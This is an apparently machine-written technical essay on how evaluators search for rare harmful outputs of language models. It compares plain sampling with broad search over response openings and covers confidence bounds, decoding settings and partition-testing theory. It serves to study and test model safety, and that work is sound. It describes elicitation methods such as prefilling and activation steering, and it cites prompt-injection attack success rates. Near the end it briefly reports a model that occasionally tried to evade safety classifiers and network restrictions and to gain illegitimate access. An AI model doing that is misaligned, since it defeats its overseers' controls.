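# Sampling probability and branch breadth in the search for rare failures of language models

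## What is searched, and what is traded against what?

Developers and outside evaluators test language models for safety by sending them requests and checking whether the answers are harmful. Many of the failures they look for are rare. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may still comply with one of them once in ten thousand attempts, so a tester who asks fifty times will probably see nothing wrong. In public use, the same failure turns up regularly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, which produces one harmful answer a day on average.

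An evaluator has limited computing time to search for rare failures. They can sample answers as the model ordinarily produces them, or make the model start from openings it seldom produces and see how it continues. The two methods can find different failures, with different amounts of computing time.

### The generation tree

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step until it draws a special token that marks the end. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) represents all possible responses to a prompt as a generation tree. The root is the empty response, each step down adds one token, and each leaf is a complete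 response. A prefix is the part of a response written so far, and each prefix is one node of the tree. A branch is a prefix together with everything that can follow it.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it. Suppose a prompt asks whether a museum opens on Mondays. The model gives "No" a probability of 0.6 as the first token, then gives a comma 0.9, "sorry" 0.5, and the end marker 0.8. The response "No, sorry" has probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.216.

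Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than one, so long responses are improbable even when the model assigns high probability to each token. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure a model's "branching factor", the effective number of choices it has per token (formally, the exponential of the average entropy per token). They report a branching factor of only 1.28 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct answering science and mathematics questions. At that branching factor, a typical 200-token answer has a probability of about 1.28 to the power −200, or roughly 4 in 10²².

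A class of responses can be likely even when each response in it is very unlikely. Suppose the first token determines whether a response refuses (probability 0.99) or complies (0.01), and each of the next 100 positions has two equally likely wordings. There are then about 1.3 × 10³⁰ different refusals and just as many compliant answers. Each refusal has a probability near 8 × 10⁻³¹ and each compliant answer one near 8 × 10⁻³³, yet the model complies in one response out of a hundred. A tiny probability for one harmful text is therefore very weak evidence about how often the model produces harmful text.

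Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For most of their experiments on dangerous chemistry and biology, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because this takes only a single pass of the model. They note that this measurement misses rewordings with the same content. As a check, they also sampled 100 or 500 answers per prompt from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and counted those that contained a telltale word. This comes closer to measuring the quantity of interest but takes far more computation.

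### Branches, failures and the judge

Three quantities describe where failures sit in the tree. The branch probability, q, is the chance that the model, sampling normally, enters a given branch. The failure rate within a branch, h, is the chance that a response is a failure, given that it has entered that branch. The failure probability, p, is the chance that one normally sampled response to the prompt is a failure, and it equals the sum of q × h over the branches. The sum is correct only if the branches do not overlap and together cover the whole tree. Here is an invented prompt with three branches:

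| How the response opens | q | h | q × h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 0.950 | 0.0001 | 0.000095 |
| Refusal with general remarks | 0.049 | 0.01 | 0.00049 |
| Direct answer | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |

The failure probability is about 0.0011, or roughly one response in 900. Nearly half of it comes from a branch that the model enters once in a thousand responses.

The judge, meaning the rule or person that labels each response, determines what counts as a failure. Nazeri and colleagues allow for a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or human moderators. A word list is quick, but it also flags a refusal that happens to contain a listed word. A classifier needs a cut-off. Angell and colleagues use one that gives scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count 0.75 and above as harmful; a lower cut-off could raise p without any change in the model. Nazeri and colleagues also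 require that every continuation of a harmful prefix be harmful too, so a search can stop at that prefix and count the whole branch as failed. This condition suits a word list better than a human reader who would excuse an opening that the rest of the answer takes back.

The generation budget is how much text the evaluator can generate, counted here in tokens. Counting finished responses would be unfair to methods that abandon a response partway and so generate only some of its tokens. Nazeri and colleagues gave every method they compared the same total, about 1,000 tokens in their main experiments, which is enough for about eight answers at the maximum length of 128 tokens. Judging responses with a model also takes substantial resources, so Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, first screen out obvious refusals with simple pattern matching. Where people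 read the results, the number of finished responses may matter more than the number of tokens.

### Decoding settings

Decoding settings adjust the model's token probabilities before a token is drawn. Temperature (T) raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Values below 1 favour the likely tokens further, values above 1 flatten the distribution, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), which reduces the tree to a single path. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, such as 0.9. After either cut, the software rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

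If three tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, a temperature of 2 raises the last from 1% to about 7%, and a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to about 0.01%. Top-p at 0.95 removes that token, along with the branch that starts from it and any failures in that branch. So p depends on the decoding settings as well as the model, prompt and judge, and a reported value is incomplete without those settings.

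In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) drew 64 responses per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks of harmful requests. The discovery rate, meaning the share of prompts with at least one failure, rose with temperature and with top-p. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one prompt and saw no failures at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0.

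A decoding setting that barely changes a model's average accuracy can still change p a great deal, because the average depends mostly on the likely branches, while rare failures can depend on exactly those tokens that the setting excludes or restores. Large changes in p are therefore compatible with the finding of Yang and colleagues that safety-trained and instruction-trained models respond rather little to decoding settings. In their tests, the accuracy of Llama-3-70B-Instruct on science questions fell only from 78.5% to 75.9% between the narrowest and widest settings.

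### Following the likely branches or opening the unlikely ones

Independent sampling draws each complete response from the model's own distribution without regard to the others, so it visits branches in proportion to q. Out of 1,000 responses to the invented prompt, about 950 would be plain refusals, 49 would add general remarks, and one would begin as a direct answer. A broad search can use different proportions. It might start a third of its responses in each branch, or first explore the branches the model is least likely to produce.

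Breadth is the number of different early branches a search visits. On a fixed budget, visiting more branches leaves fewer continuations for each, and a branch with a low failure rate usually needs many continuations before a failure appears. Whether more breadth finds more failures depends on which branches contain them, and the evaluator does not know that beforehand.

There is reason to expect some failures among a model's less likely responses. Lin and colleagues observe that safety-trained models tend to concentrate refusals on their high-probability paths, and Hajra and colleagues note that independent sampling mostly returns the same refusal. But even if top-k leaves only ten tokens at each step, a 20-token response has 10²⁰ possible paths, as Lin and colleagues calculate, and many of the improbable ones are likely to be just bad prose. Hajra and colleagues also warn that very high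 temperatures produce incoherent text. A broad search therefore needs some guide to which unlikely branches are worth the compute.

The output-space search described here keeps the prompt fixed. Much of the work on provoking failures instead varies the prompt until the model fails, which Hajra and colleagues call input-space search.

### Three aims

Evaluators want different things from a search, and a method that serves one aim well can be poor at another.

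Some searches look for a single failure, as proof that the model can fail on a given prompt. Lin and colleagues ask whether, for a given model, prompt, decoding settings and judge, there is a harmful response whose probability is above a chosen limit. Their system, BOA, stops at the first one it finds. Finding a harmful response settles the question, but a search that finds none shows only that there were none among the responses it checked.

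Others want many kinds of failure, usually because they mean to repair the model or have people review the results. For them, twenty paraphrases of one harmful answer are little more useful than one, and stopping at the first success is not enough. Hajra and colleagues designed Progressive Diverse Population Sampling to return a small set of responses that differ in meaning. When they trained models on the failures found, the discovery rate after training was 24% with failures from their method, 36% with those from independent sampling and 41% with those from diverse beam search, an older technique for varied output. This is decent evidence that variety matters apart from the number of failures found, though it comes from the method's designers.

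The third aim is to estimate p, which requires accounting for how the search found its failures. Suppose a broad search of the invented prompt puts a third of its responses in each branch. About 17% of them will be failures, some 157 times the true failure probability. The raw count is useless as an estimate until each response is weighted by the model's probability of the response divided by the search method's probability of producing it. Angell and colleagues design their search around these importance weights. Nazeri and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of the separate harmful branches they find, which gives a lower bound on p, provided the judge is right.

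### Rare over responses, rare over prompts

A language model's failure may be rare because it occurs in only one of ten thousand responses to a given prompt, or because it occurs reliably but on only one prompt in ten thousand. Angell and colleagues describe these as two axes, the distribution of outputs and the distribution of inputs.

The clearest study of the input side is by Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They run small models at temperature 0, so a given prompt always produces the same output. The failure probability for any single prompt is therefore either 0 or 1, and searching over responses would find nothing new. Only the prompts vary. Wu and Hilton draw them at random, token by token, and estimate how often the model's next token is a particular one. The true frequencies range from one in a billion to one in a hundred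 thousand. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a plainer account of the same work, acknowledges that single tokens at temperature 0 are unrealistic, since the behaviours people worry about probably involve long stretches of text.

The work of Jones and colleagues falls between the two. Their "elicitation probability" is the failure probability of one prompt, but they ask how large the highest such probability becomes as the number of prompts grows. From 900 prompts they forecast the worst case among 90,000, and for misuse 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten. They also show how the two kinds of rarity combine. If 100,000 prompts each have a failure probability of one in 100,000 and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%, even though no prompt stands out as dangerous.

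Ordinary testing can miss many failures that occur in only a small fraction of a model's responses to a prompt. Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests without adversarial rewording. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed on 1.6% of them. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it failed at least once on 74%. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The larger figures depend heavily on the judge's accuracy, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself mark about 63% of the requests as failures. They also found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request can shift its failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so a result for one prompt may not hold for similar wordings.

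### What access each search needs

Independent sampling needs only the sampled text and a judge. Everything beyond it asks for more.

Token probabilities let the evaluator compute how likely a response was, and so apply a probability limit or an importance weight. Continuing from a chosen prefix, often called prefilling, lets a search open a branch directly. BOA needs both because it extends partial responses and tracks their probabilities. Hajra and colleagues' method also depends on continuing partial responses. Internal activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, can guide the search. Nazeri and colleagues compare 64 harmful responses with 64 harmless ones to find a direction in the activations associated with harm, then expand the prefixes whose activations point in that direction. Angell and colleagues add such a direction to the activations so that the altered model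 produces harmful text more often.

Developers testing their own models have all of this, as does anyone who downloads an open model, but users of commercial services often do not. OpenAI's technical reference page *Create chat completion* says that the available parameters differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message saying that token probabilities are not available for reasoning models, though the user could still get some from GPT-5.1. Prefilling has also become less widely available. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended it to customers, but in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a Databricks user, cormierjohn, posted an error showing that Claude Opus 4.7 does not support it.

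An outsider who can only sample text has to wait for an unlikely branch to come up by chance. In the invented example, the direct answer comes up about once in every 1,000 responses.

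## How many plain samples does it take to see a rare failure?

With independent sampling, the length of that wait depends only on the failure probability, p. A single response avoids failure with probability 1 − p. Each response is independent of the others, so N responses all avoid failure with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses (p = 0.0001), this gives:

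| Responses sampled | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 30,000 | 95.0% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

A run of 10,000 samples contains a one-in-10,000 failure once on average, but some runs contain it two or three times, and more than a third do not contain it at all.

To find how many samples give a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, we set (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 and solve for N, which gives N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −2.996, and for small p the denominator is almost exactly −p, so N is about 3/p. This is about 30,000 samples when p = 0.0001 and three million when p = 0.000001. A 50% chance takes about 0.7/p samples, and a 99% chance about 4.6/p.

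At 200 tokens per response, 30,000 samples come to six million tokens for one prompt. Sampling every prompt in a 313-prompt benchmark that many times would take almost 1.9 billion tokens.

### What a clean result permits one to say

An evaluator usually doesn't know p, but can use the same formula to work out how large p could be after N responses without a failure. If p were 0.003, 1,000 responses would contain no failures only about 5% of the time, and a larger p would make that even less likely. So 1,000 responses without a failure rule out values of p above about 0.003, at 95% confidence. For other sample sizes the limit is about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three.

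A limit of 0.3% is not very reassuring for a serious failure. If users sent that prompt 10,000 times a day, the model could still produce 30 failures daily.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which Nazeri and colleagues use as a baseline, extends this reasoning to any number of failures. Suppose an evaluator sees x failures in N responses and wants 95% confidence. The upper limit is the value of p at which x or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit is the value at which x or more would. With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/N). For 1,000 clean responses, the upper limit is 0.37%, slightly above the 0.3% given by the rule of three, because half of the 5% error is allotted to the lower limit even when that limit is zero and excludes nothing.

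"95% confidence" means that, over many uses of the procedure, at least 95% of the intervals it produces contain the true p. It does not mean that p has a 95% chance of lying inside one particular interval. That claim would require an assumption about which values of p were plausible before the test.

The interval stays wide until several failures have turned up. One failure in 10,000 responses is compatible with any p from about 0.00025% to 0.056%, so the upper limit is more than 200 times the lower. Angell and colleagues use the example of ten failures in 10,000, which narrows the interval to between 0.048% and 0.18% (their paper prints the upper limit with the wrong exponent).

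Small samples leave the failure rate very uncertain. With about 1,000 tokens per setting, Nazeri and colleagues saw no failures from the open model Phi-4, but in most settings the upper limit on its failure rate was 26%. By the formula, that limit corresponds to about a dozen responses. On another prompt, the same number of tokens gave an upper limit of 3.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, which implies about 95 responses. Llama probably produced more responses because its refusals were shorter.

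These limits assume that the evaluator fixed N in advance. Nazeri and colleagues show that the interval jumps when a failure appears, so someone who watches it and stops sampling when the result looks favourable will report a limit that is too low. The limits also apply only to failures that the judge detects. If the judge detects half of all failures, p could still be as high as about 0.6% after 1,000 samples with no detected failure.

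### Why discovery slows down over many prompts

Most evaluations cover many prompts and report the discovery rate. If every prompt had the same p, the discovery rate would follow the formula above and approach 100% quickly. When p differs between prompts, the rise is slower. Suppose a quarter of the prompts in a test have p = 0.1, a quarter 0.01, a quarter 0.001 and a quarter 0.0001. The average is about 0.028. The table compares this mixture with a test in which every prompt has p = 0.028:

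| Samples per prompt | Discovery rate, mixed prompts | Discovery rate, identical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 19% | 25% |
| 100 | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 68% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 91% | over 99.9% |

The easy prompts fail early. After that, most of the additional samples go to prompts that almost never fail.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when this slow rise follows a power law, meaning that the share of prompts still without a failure eventually shrinks in proportion to N^−b for some constant b. This depends only on the prompts with very small p, because the prompts still without a failure after N samples are mostly those with p below about 1/N. If the density of prompts near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share with p below 1/N is proportional to N^−b. They also proved that, under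 mild conditions, discovery follows a power law only if the density near zero has this form.

The simplest case is a set of prompts whose failure probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging (1 − p)^N over that range gives 1/(N + 1), so b is 1, and taking ten times as many samples leaves about a tenth as many prompts with undiscovered failures. With b = 0.3, ten times as many samples only halve that number, so an evaluator who had found failures on 80% of prompts would need ten times as many samples to reach 90% and a hundred times as many to reach 95%.

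Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study of attacks on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B, using 159 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. On each prompt, discovery followed the fast exponential curve. Averaged over prompts, it followed a power law for every model except Llama 3 8B, which failed on every prompt within the sampling budget and so had no group of very resistant prompts to slow the average. The attempts were attacks rather than plain repeats of a request, but the mathematics is the same for any independent attempts.

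Schaeffer and colleagues also propose a way to forecast the curve from a smaller test. They fit a distribution to each prompt's failure count, including the prompts with no failures. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a straight line to the discovery curve on logarithmic axes. I would be somewhat cautious about such a forecast far beyond the tested range.

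A prompt with no failures in 1,000 samples might have a failure probability of p = 0.0005 or p = 0.0000001, and where the estimate falls in that range depends on the assumed shape of the fitted distribution.

### Two experiments with plain samples

The largest test of plain repetition is the one by Angell and colleagues, whose 313 requests come from StrongREJECT, another benchmark of harmful requests. At 10,000 responses per request, it took 3.13 million responses per model, all sampled at temperature 1.0. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful response for all five models:

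| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Which model fails on more requests can depend on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at small sample sizes, but on more after 1,000 samples per request. This can happen when one model has fewer requests with a moderate p and more with a very small p. A ranking based on one response per request therefore may not hold when the models answer the same request thousands of times.

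The two columns differ in both temperature and number of responses, so repetition alone may not account for the whole gap. Judge errors are the larger worry, but the Olmo result roughly limits how common they could be. If the judge made random errors at the same rate on every request, a rate above about two in 100,000 would have produced more than the 17.9% observed. The same error rate on Llama-3.1-8B's responses would explain at most 18 of its 74 percentage points. This check is only approximate, because one model's refusals may be easier to misjudge than another's, but it suggests that most of the Llama result is real.

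Even after this test, the rule of three allows a p of up to 0.03% for any one of the requests on which Olmo never failed. Lowering that bound takes more plain samples, so Angell and colleagues designed an estimator that needs fewer.

In their smaller preliminary experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hajra and colleagues also varied the number of samples, holding temperature and top-p at 1. More samples raised the discovery rate on all four benchmarks, just as a higher temperature and a larger top-p had done. Their main experiments give figures for the same model under plain sampling:

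| Benchmark | 16 samples | 64 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 49% | 75% | 98% |
| JailbreakBench | 63% | 87% | 99% |
| HarmBench | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 82% | 95% | 100% |

Hajra and colleagues' results with plain samples show the slowing that Schaeffer and colleagues described. If all the AdvBench prompts had the same p, a discovery rate of 49% after 16 samples would imply 93% after 64, but Hajra and colleagues found 75%. The slowing is stronger for a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Its discovery rate on AdvBench rose from 15% after 64 samples to 56% after 1,024, whereas it would have reached 93% if all the prompts had the same p.

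Drawing more samples raises the chance of seeing a failure without changing p, whereas a higher temperature or a larger top-p changes p. An evaluator who finds a failure at temperature 1.5 has learned something about the model, but cannot use the failure rate at that temperature in calculations for a product that runs at 0.7.

The two studies got considerably different results for Qwen2.5-7B, although both sampled at temperature 1. Angell and colleagues found failures on 63.9% of requests after 10,000 samples, while Hajra and colleagues found them on at least 98% after about a tenth as many. The results most likely differ because the studies used different requests and different judges, so discovery rates from separate studies are a poor basis for comparing models, even at equal sample counts.

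### How many attempts evaluators make

Typical evaluations use far fewer samples. According to Angell and colleagues, safety tests, particularly in work on jailbreaking, often take a single output per prompt, though some take hundreds. If p is 0.0001, 200 samples have only a 2% chance of including a failure.

Developers publish reports called system cards with their new models. In recent cards, the clearest figures by number of attempts concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives results for up to 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. In a restricted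 coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. If those had been independent samples with the same p, the rule of three would still allow p to be as high as 1.5%.

Attack success rates for the previous model also rose slowly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Some targets evidently resisted far better than others, but attackers may also adapt between attempts, so these figures are not a clean test of the sampling formula.

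Companies differ in how many attack attempts they make when testing a model. In a comparison of somewhat older system cards, VentureBeat lists attack campaigns of 200 attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and single attempts for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

Other figures come from many different tasks rather than repeats of one prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that during internal use the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to gain illegitimate access to a service. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a test on similar work would need about 30,000 completions for a 95% chance of seeing one. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the model never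 tried to get around an automatic review system. If every task offered an opportunity to do so, the rule of three puts the average rate below about 0.006%.

An average over many prompts can hide a few dangerous ones. Suppose an evaluator tries 1,000 prompts once each, and four of them fail half of the time. About one such test in 16 would show no failures. Trying each prompt ten times would almost certainly expose all four.

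### Repeated refusals and unseen kinds of response

The near-identical refusals that make up most of a plain sample are useful for estimating p, since each is further evidence that failures are rare. For finding failures, they are mostly wasted, and the waste grows when the evaluator wants to find several kinds. Suppose one kind of failure has a probability of 0.001 and another 0.00001. A run of 30,000 samples will contain about 30 examples of the first kind but has only a 26% chance of containing any of the second.

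An evaluator can use the Good-Turing estimate to judge how likely the next response is to be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds of response that have appeared exactly once, divided by the total number of responses.

A kind with probability r appears exactly once in N samples with probability N × r × (1 − r)^(N−1). Dividing by N leaves r × (1 − r)^(N−1), which is the chance that N − 1 samples miss this kind and the next one produces it. Summing this over all kinds gives the chance that the next response is of a new kind.

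The estimate also works for failures alone. Suppose 10,000 responses include 12 failures of three kinds, which appeared eight times, three times and once. The estimated chance that the next response is a failure of a new kind is 1 in 10,000, compared with 12 in 10,000 for a failure of any kind. The first figure is very rough because it is based on only one kind seen once. If no kind has appeared exactly once, the estimate is zero, but unseen kinds may still exist. By the rule of three, any particular one could have a probability of up to 3/N.

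The method is nearly useless when applied to the exact text of responses. Long responses almost never repeat word for word, so nearly every one would count as a kind seen once, and the estimate would be close to 100% even if the model only refused. The evaluator therefore has to group responses by meaning first, and the result depends on how finely they do it. Treating every change of tone as a new kind raises the estimate, while putting all harmful answers in one group hides the differences among them that the evaluator wants to find.

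Some evidence suggests that such grouping can separate failures from refusals. Hajra and colleagues plotted 1,024 responses from Llama-2-13B-Chat to three harmful requests, using averages of the model's internal activations to place similar responses close together. For most requests, the harmful responses formed compact clusters mostly separate from the safe ones, with some overlap. The overlap matters because a few misplaced responses may be the only examples of a rare failure. A response that opens with a warning and then complies, like some that Nazeri and colleagues found, could easily end up among the refusals. It is safer to have the judge label every response first and then group the failures separately.

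Good-Turing also requires independent samples from the model's own distribution. If a search favours unlikely branches, the number of kinds seen once depends on the search method as well as the model, so that count alone no longer estimates the chance that a user's next output will be of an unseen kind.

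## When does spreading over branches beat following the likely ones?

An evaluator who can choose how responses begin does not have to wait for a rare branch to come up, and can decide how many samples each branch gets.

Since the 1970s, software engineers have debated a similar choice between testing a program on random inputs and partition testing, which divides the possible inputs into groups and tests some from every group. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the dispute to two books, one of which dismissed random testing as probably the poorest method while the other recommended it for a program's final tests. Duran and Ntafos ran simulations in 1984 and found, to many people's surprise, that partition testing was only slightly better than random testing at detecting faults. *STADS* (2018) recounts later work showing that the value of partition testing depends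 on the failure rate in each group. The formal results apply to the generation tree if each branch is treated as a group of inputs and the branch probability q as that group's share of all inputs.

### The chance of finding a failure

Within a single branch, the formula for plain samples still holds, with h_i in place of p: n_i samples from branch i all avoid failure with probability (1 − h_i)^n_i. Multiplying these numbers over all branches gives the chance that the whole search finds nothing. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

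1 − Π(1 − h_i)^n_i

where Π stands for the product over all branches. Chen and colleagues give this formula for partition testing. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, use it to compare tests of self-driving cars on chosen scenarios with tests over randomly driven miles. For a language model, the formula requires that the evaluator choose only the opening and let the model continue with its usual probabilities.

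A simpler measure is the expected number of failures, which is the sum of n_i × h_i over the branches. Chen and Yu (1996) used it to compare testing methods in *On the expected number of failures detected by subdomain testing*. When failures are rare enough, the two measures are nearly equal.

Take a prompt to which the model can respond with eleven openings. One is a refusal with q = 0.99, and the other ten have q = 0.001 each. The budget is 110 samples. Independent sampling puts about 109 of them in the refusal branch and about one in the other ten branches combined. Equal allocation puts ten in every branch. The table shows how the two do when one rare opening leads to failure half the time, and when failures instead occur only after the refusal opening, at a rate of 1%:

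| Where the failures are | Independent sampling: chance of finding one (expected number) | Ten samples per opening: chance of finding one (expected number) |
|---|---|---|
| One rare opening, h = 0.5 | 5.4% (0.055) | 99.9% (5) |
| Refusal opening, h = 0.01 | 66.5% (1.09) | 9.6% (0.1) |

Chen and colleagues describe a conversion from *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (Nair, James and colleagues, 1998) that puts such results on one scale. It finds the failure probability at which independent sampling would have the same chance of success. When the failures follow one rare opening, ten samples per opening do as well as independent sampling would if the model failed 6.1% of the time, although its true failure probability is 0.05%. When the failures follow the refusal, the equivalent rate is only 0.09%, against a true rate of 0.99%.

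Real models appear to fail on both likely and unlikely paths. In one test of Llama 3.1 8B, Lin and colleagues found failures on 12.5% of prompts under their strictest limit on how unlikely a path could be, and on 31.25% under their loosest.

### The correlation condition

Equal allocation yields more expected failures than independent sampling exactly when q and h are negatively correlated across branches, meaning that more likely branches tend to have lower failure rates. The short proof is derived here from the formulas above, not taken from the testing papers.

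With N samples, independent sampling expects N × Σ q_i h_i failures, where Σ stands for the sum over all branches. Equal allocation over k branches expects N × H, where H is the plain average of the failure rates. Since the branch probabilities add up to one, their average is 1/k, and the covariance of q and h is

(1/k) × Σ q_i h_i − (1/k) × H

Multiplying this covariance by k × N gives the expected failures from independent sampling minus those from equal allocation. If the covariance is negative, equal allocation finds more failures on average. The correlation always has the same sign as the covariance. The covariance calculation gives every branch equal weight, however likely the branch is.

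In the eleven-branch example, spreading over branches produces more failures on average than independent sampling if the ten rare openings have a higher average failure rate than the refusal opening. If one rare opening fails half the time and the other nine never do, that average is 5%. Independent sampling would then produce more failures on average only if the refusal opening failed more than 5% of the time.

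If only one of k branches contains failures, equal allocation finds more of them on average than sampling by probability whenever that branch's probability is below 1/k, which is about 9% with eleven branches. Zhao and colleagues reach a similar result for driving tests. When all the failures occur in one of k types of scenario, equal allocation does better if that type makes up much less than 1/k of real driving, and worse if it makes up much more.

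A negative correlation also means that equal allocation is at least as likely as independent sampling to find a failure. But independent sampling can have the higher expected number of failures and still be less likely to find any. Suppose the refusal opening fails 6% of the time, one rare opening fails half the time, and the budget is only 11 samples. Independent sampling finds 0.66 failures on average and has a 49% chance of finding any. Taking one sample per opening finds 0.56 on average and has a 53% chance. Independent sampling more often finds several failures in one run and none in another, and the extra failures don't help someone who needs only one.

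### A thousand rare openings

A real model has far more than ten rare openings. Suppose the same total probability of 0.01 is divided among 1,000 rare openings, each with q = 0.00001, and one of them fails half the time. The budget of 110 samples no longer covers every opening, but an evaluator who samples once from each of 110 different openings, chosen at random, has an 11% chance of including the dangerous one and a 5.5% chance of seeing it fail. With 110 independent samples, the chance of seeing that failure is about 0.06%.

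Breadth is still about a hundred times as likely to succeed, but its lead has fallen from about 95 percentage points to five. Taking ten samples for each of the 1,001 openings, or 10,010 in total, would restore the 99.9% chance.

This loss occurs because the failures are concentrated in one opening out of very many. If the dangerous opening from the original example had split into 100 variants that each failed half the time, visiting 110 random openings would still find a failure over 99% of the time.

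Grouping the openings helps only if the groups separate dangerous openings from safe ones. If an evaluator sorts the 1,000 openings at random into ten groups of 100, the group with the dangerous opening has a failure rate of 0.5%, and ten samples from it find a failure 4.9% of the time. If the dangerous opening is instead in a group of five, the group's failure rate is 10%, and ten samples find a failure 65% of the time. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, argue that a partition for testing programs is only as good as the information used to define it. They add that when the faults are unknown, the ideal partition for exposing them is also unknown.

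Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply equal allocation to groups of this kind in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their method generates many responses in parallel and pauses at set points to group the unfinished ones by a signal of how likely they are to end in the rare behaviour, such as a score or the model's internal activations. Every group that contains at least one response then gets about the same number of continuations, whatever its probability. The method does this by copying prefixes in thinly populated groups and dropping some from crowded ones. It keeps a probability weight for each prefix so that the extra copies do not distort the final estimate.

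Even without a signal of danger, spreading samples out can help if failures cluster. Chen and colleagues tested 12 programs with adaptive random testing, which picks each new test to be far from those already run. On nine, it needed far fewer tests to find the first failure, in some cases half as many. On the other three, where the failures were scattered as isolated points, the gain was too small to be statistically significant. The benefit of breadth for a language model depends heavily on whether its failures cluster by opening, which has to be tested empirically.

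### Allocations that limit the loss

Giving each branch samples in proportion to its probability never does worse than independent sampling. Chen and colleagues call this proportional sampling and report a proof that no other fixed rule has the same guarantee wherever the failures are. If h_i is the failure rate in branch i, the chance of a miss under proportional sampling is the weighted geometric mean of the numbers 1 − h_i, raised to the power N. Under independent sampling, it is the weighted arithmetic mean raised to the same power, and a geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean.

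*PSALM* (2025) examines whether the guarantee holds in metamorphic testing, which checks relations between a program's outputs on related inputs. The guarantee does hold for a generation tree, because the inequality requires only that the branches do not overlap and that samples within each branch follow the model's own probabilities.

With 1,000 samples, proportional sampling gives 990 to the refusal opening and one to each rare opening. If one rare opening fails half the time, proportional sampling has a 50% chance of finding a failure, compared with 39% for independent sampling. Chen and colleagues also report a modest gain in experiments with errors planted in published programs, where a refined version of proportional sampling beat random testing by about 7.5% on average.

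With only 110 samples, exact proportions would give each rare opening about a tenth of a sample. Chen and colleagues describe the Basic Maximin Algorithm, which avoids this by starting with one sample per group, then giving each further sample to the group with the fewest samples relative to its size. In the example, each rare opening gets one sample and the refusal opening gets 100. The chance of finding a failure is then 50% if one rare opening fails half the time, and 63% if the refusal opening fails 1% of the time.

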